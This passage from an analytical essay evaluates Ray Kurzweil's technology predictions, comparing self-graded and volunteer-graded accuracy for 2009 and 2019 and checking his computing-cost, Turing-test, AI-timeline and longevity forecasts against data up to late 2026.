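Kurzweil does about as well as Asimov and Clarke, but he was looking only ten years ahead. However, his forecasts may have been harder. Arb rated difficulty on a five-point scale, and on the two hardest levels Clarke's share of correct forecasts rose to 58 percent while Heinlein's fell to 6 percent. The volunteers who graded Kurzweil did not rate difficulty. Karnofsky acknowledges there is no clear numerical benchmark. He notices that people often present their interesting predictions with great confidence and get 40 to 50 percent of them right. Counting the forecasts for 2019, he places Kurzweil somewhere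 between "mediocre" and "fine".

Andy Hines, a professional futurist, read Kurzweil's report and called the grades "essentially sound", apart from a few possible quibbles. In a similar review of forecasts he had helped to make in the 1990s, he rated 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct. He thought this was not quite as good as Kurzweil's result, though the two categories total 88 percent. He also mentions that Ed Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, reported 67 percent for forecasts going back to the late 1960s. The numbers are similar, but Hines was grading his own work, as Kurzweil was, and he didn't publish a regrading of Kurzweil's items.

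In *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, a newsletter from early 2026, Diamandis repeats the figure, calls it "extraordinary" and acknowledges that it comes from Kurzweil's own report. He discloses that Kurzweil is his mentor, and the newsletter offers readers a ticket to an event with Kurzweil if they buy 100 copies of Diamandis's new book. He also quotes Bill Gates, who called Kurzweil "the best at predicting the future of artificial intelligence". Gates is a knowledgeable source, but his praise does not address the 147 forecasts. Diamandis writes that Kurzweil has been right about when things would happen, but his list of successes includes self-driving cars, which Kurzweil himself had marked wrong for 2009.

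## Were the forecasts for 2019 late or wrong?

Kurzweil has one defense that doesn't depend on how his correct predictions are counted. In his 2010 self-assessment, he imagined an AI passing the Turing test in 2033, four years after the date he had predicted. He would lose his bet with Mitch Kapor, but he thought the AI would still vindicate his vision of the future, since his critics had said such a machine was centuries away or would never exist.

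In that case he would have a point, because someone who said "never" in 1999 would have been much further off than someone who said 2029. But in his example, a forecast made thirty years ahead is off by four years. With proportionally the same error, his forecasts for 2019, made twenty years ahead, should have come true by about 2022.

Other forecasters have been stricter with themselves. *Predictions*, from the annual State of AI Report, scores the report's own past forecasts. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. A year later it marked this as a miss, although by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. *Predictions* found that the report's misses had more to do with timing than direction, but added that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a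 forecast".

The bet with Kapor runs until the end of 2029. Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), three judges each interview a computer and three humans for two hours apiece, and the computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. Kurzweil has not tried to win on easier terms. In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript of his conversation with it and expected a long period of dubious claims.

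Nobody had won the bet by October 2025. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, had turned it into a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. By that October, users there gave an AI an 85 percent chance of passing in time. Arranging the judges may be harder than building a machine that can pass. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research center at Cambridge, notes that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

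### The 2020 grading

Kurzweil appears never to have published an item-by-item grading of his forecasts for 2019, as he did for 2009. The most detailed assessment is a second volunteer grading, which Stuart Armstrong organized in 2020. He divided the forecasts into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned 3,078 assessments, with two dozen volunteers grading every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the rounded results, which are much worse than those of the 2013 grading.

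| Assessment | Forecasts for 2009 | Forecasts for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Without the undecided assessments, about 26 percent fall on the true side, compared with 48 percent for 2009.

Different rules may explain part of the drop. In 2013 a forecast still counted if it came true two years late, but in 2020 the volunteers had to judge the world of 2019 and ignore the pandemic. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place remotely. That was true in many places for a while in 2020, so by his rule of "a year or two" he could have called both forecasts "essentially correct". But people had been able to meet and study online for years before the pandemic forced them to, and had mostly preferred not to.

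The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements and marked all five false. Two were that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and that people could mistake a projected person for one who was physically present. The other three concerned a fully convincing simulation of touch, which people would use for medical examinations and sex, often preferring it even with a human partner nearby. These five statements describe closely related technology, so much the same mistake is counted against Kurzweil several times, just as he had counted his reading machines several times in his own favor. If the five were merged into one, about half of the assessments would still be "false".

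Volunteers gave the best average grade to the statement that a human underclass would remain an issue. The next best was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically their every move. Armstrong gave Kurzweil credit for that one, which was far from obvious in 1999. Kurzweil had also written that it was "now fully recognized" that the brain has many specialized regions. More volunteers answered "cannot decide" on this statement than on any other, perhaps because anatomists had recognized these regions long before he wrote the book.

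### Ten years late or half as fast

Armstrong considered two ways Kurzweil could be right about what would happen but wrong about when. Kurzweil might be a decade too optimistic, in which case most of his forecasts for 2019 should be true in 2029. Or change might happen at half the speed he expected, in which case a forecast made twenty years ahead would take forty years to come true and should be checked in 2039.

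Some of Kurzweil's readers have suggested that his chapter on 2009 was mostly accurate by 2019. Even if a careful regrading confirmed this, it would not show which of the two explanations is right. The book came out ten years before 2009, so the predictions would come true in 2019 whether they were ten years late or took twice as long as he expected. The two explanations give different dates only for the later chapters.

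Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. If everything in the book is ten years late, that should happen in 2039, and if everything takes twice as long, it should happen in 2059. A machine that passes in 2029 would confirm the forecast, but it would also show that no single delay applies to the whole book.

A better score in 2029 would be weak evidence that the forecasts were late rather than wrong. Many of them, such as the forecast that computers have replaced their spinning disks with electronic memory, stay true once they come true. Barring a disaster, the score for such a list can only rise, even if Kurzweil had picked the dates at random. The evidence would be stronger if the remaining forecasts came true at about the same time, after a delay that somebody had named in advance. A grader would also have to keep counting forecasts that other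 technology has made unnecessary.

### Six forecasts in late 2026

Seven years after 2019, six of the more important forecasts stand as follows. *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019* includes three of them in its extracts from the book's timeline, and the other three come from the chapter itself.

| Forecast for 2019 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People are beginning to have relationships with automated companions, teachers and lovers | True |
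| People mostly use computers through gestures and spoken conversation | Computers handle speech well, but people still mostly type and tap |
| Nearly all roads have automated driving systems | Driverless taxis operate in some cities, and people drive most cars |
| Virtual-reality displays in glasses and contact lenses are the main interface | Phones and other flat screens are the main interface |
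| Three-dimensional nanotube lattices are a prevalent form of circuitry | Commercial processors are made of silicon |
| Expected life span is over 100 years | About 79 years in the United States |

The forecast about companions may have come true on time. Kurzweil wrote only that people were "beginning" to have such relationships, and Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, came out in 2017. He deserves credit for it, because few people in 1999 would have expected anybody to fall in love with a program within twenty years.

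Spoken conversation fits the timing defense fairly well. Computers now understand and produce speech about as well as Kurzweil described, so the technology arrived late, but not decades late. However, he predicted that most interaction with computers would be through speech and gestures, and people still type much of what they say in their long conversations with computers. A generous grader could count swiping on a touchscreen as a gesture.

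On driving, he repeated his mistake about intelligent roads from the chapter for 2009 and added that people would no longer be allowed to drive on highways. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he explains the delay by saying that computers will drive much more safely than humans, but nobody wants any accidents in the meantime. That is plausible, but it means the date depended partly on public tolerance for accidents, which charts of computing power don't measure.

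The other three forecasts are harder to describe as late. Companies sell virtual-reality headsets and glasses with displays, but few people use either as their main way of reaching other people or the web. On nanotubes, Kurzweil said in a question-and-answer page for his 2012 book, How to Create a Mind, that three-dimensional molecular circuits were "already working experimentally". That left seven years for them to become prevalent, but chipmakers have kept improving silicon instead. They now stack memory in layers, so he was partly right about chips becoming three-dimensional. Nanotubes may still replace silicon, but we can't tell when from the delay so far.

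### The computing trend

When products fail to appear, Kurzweil can still argue that the trend behind them continued. That claim can be checked for 2019, because he predicted that a $4,000 device would perform 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain.

Future and Cosmos (2019), a critical blog, checked this in May of that year against an Apple iMac Pro. A version costing more than $10,000 could perform 11 trillion calculations per second, which the blogger called about 1,000 times too few, though the shortfall is closer to 1,800 times. But the iMac Pro was an expensive desktop computer, and Kurzweil's charts use the hardware that offers the most computing for the money.

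His own figures give a smaller gap. He told Science Friday that a dollar now bought 135 billion calculations per second. After inflation, $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $7,300 in 2023, so

7,300 × 135 billion ≈ 10^15 calculations per second

which is a twentieth of what he had predicted for four years earlier. Closing a twentyfold gap takes about 4.3 doublings. At one doubling every sixteen months, the rate in his 2024 book, that is nearly six years. The device would arrive around 2029, a decade late.

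This is good evidence for the ten-year delay, but only for hardware, and only if growth continues at his rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023 (plausibly 1.4 to 2.3 years). If it keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the device would arrive in 2030 or 2031. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI averages over all the chips sold and Kurzweil plots the best ones.

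Whether the forecast was late also depends on the brain. Kurzweil has lowered his estimate of its speed twice. In 2012 he put it at 10^14 calculations per second, and in the 2024 interview he said that matching human abilities takes "about a trillion", or 10^12. Using his 2024 figures for price and growth, a $4,000 device reaches the three estimates at very different times:

| Kurzweil's estimate for the brain | Year he gave it | $4,000 device reaches it |
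|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^16 | 1999 | about 2029 |
| 10^14 | 2012 | about 2019 |
| 10^12 | 2024 | about 2010 |

He would have been right on time with the estimate from 2012, but the original forecast included the larger number, and he can't fairly replace it afterward. He told the interviewer that he had figured a trillion calculations per second, his lowest estimate, would be needed and that this would happen in 2029. But in 2010 he had marked as correct his forecast that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2009. On his trend, a 20,000-fold cut in the estimate should move the date by about nineteen years, but he has kept 2029 throughout. So even if the date turns out to be right, it doesn't follow from the chart in the way he described.

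His 2005 forecast is doing better. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. By his 2024 figures, this should happen around 2035.

### Whether growth is still accelerating

In 2010 Kurzweil called the growth of price-performance "doubly exponential", but he told Science Friday that it was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". The growth figures in his 2024 book support the straight line. He writes that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959, or one doubling every nineteen months. His figure for 1969 to 2016 is a 2.8 billionfold gain, or one doubling every eighteen months, and since 2005 the doubling time has been sixteen months. Growth has therefore accelerated slightly, but far less than his 1999 forecast required.

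He is careless with some of these numbers. In the interview he said that price-performance rose from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion, and called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase. The increase between those figures is about 19-quadrillionfold. The error is only two doublings in more than eighty years, so it hardly affects the chart. He also said that cloud computing doubles in speed every year for the same money, which is faster than every sixteen months.

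Some of his readers still defend the double exponential. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post, adds a $270 AMD graphics card to Kurzweil's old chart and finds that it falls on the upward-bending curve. On that curve, the doubling time is already below a year, and price-performance should improve roughly a thousandfold by 2030, compared with about tenfold on a plain exponential. The post argues that studies of recent years find slower growth because they cover only one technology's S-curve.

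A reader who used to design chips replied by working out how long each hundredfold improvement had taken. The one that began in 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one ending with the AMD card took eleven. The doubling times were therefore about eleven, sixteen and twenty months, so growth has been slowing. Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 years is also about twenty months. A new technology could reverse the slowdown, but that possibility is not evidence that the trend has continued.

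Dan Luu, who gave Kurzweil 7 percent, thinks the mistake was avoidable. He accuses Kurzweil of looking at the shape of a curve and ignoring what produces it. As Luu remembers it, chipmakers around 2000 were racing to beat the industry's official roadmap, and for a few years progress looked faster than exponential. Engineers knew this couldn't last. For decades, smaller transistors had also used less power, so designers could run them faster without overheating the chip, but that benefit was about to end. Luu recalls that even undergraduate classes covered this.

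Luu also complains that Kurzweil got his upward bend by adding a single old data point to a series of silicon chips. That complaint can't apply to the chart of 49 machines, which includes many computers from before silicon. Luu's point about the engineering is stronger, and the later slowdown supports it.

### Human-level AI and longer lives

Kurzweil has been far more successful with his date for human-level AI, which he has kept at 2029. He recalls a conference at Stanford where the average guess was a hundred years and nobody else expected it within thirty. According to his 2024 book, a survey of AI experts as late as 2018 gave a combined estimate of about 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date. It later moved to as early as 2026, and he joked that this put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

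For about two decades, most experts expected this to take much longer than Kurzweil did, but they have moved toward his date while he has kept it the same. Their agreement doesn't prove him right, since they could all be wrong, but defending this forecast doesn't require reinterpreting it or excusing a delay.

Kurzweil has pushed back his forecast for longevity. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year "within ten years". People would then gain remaining life expectancy faster than they used it up. That deadline passed in 2011. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil expected this to happen in 2029, eighteen years after the original deadline. In 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that it would happen between 2029 and 2035, at most six years later than his 2016 forecast.

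The starting figure was also too high. According to Luu, American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year when Kurzweil claimed almost half a year, and the worldwide figure was about 0.3. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which doesn't show that people in the healthiest countries will live much longer. In 2024 Kurzweil said people were getting back about four months for every year they lived. He expects this gain to grow exponentially, but by his own numbers it has shrunk since 2001, from almost six months to about four.
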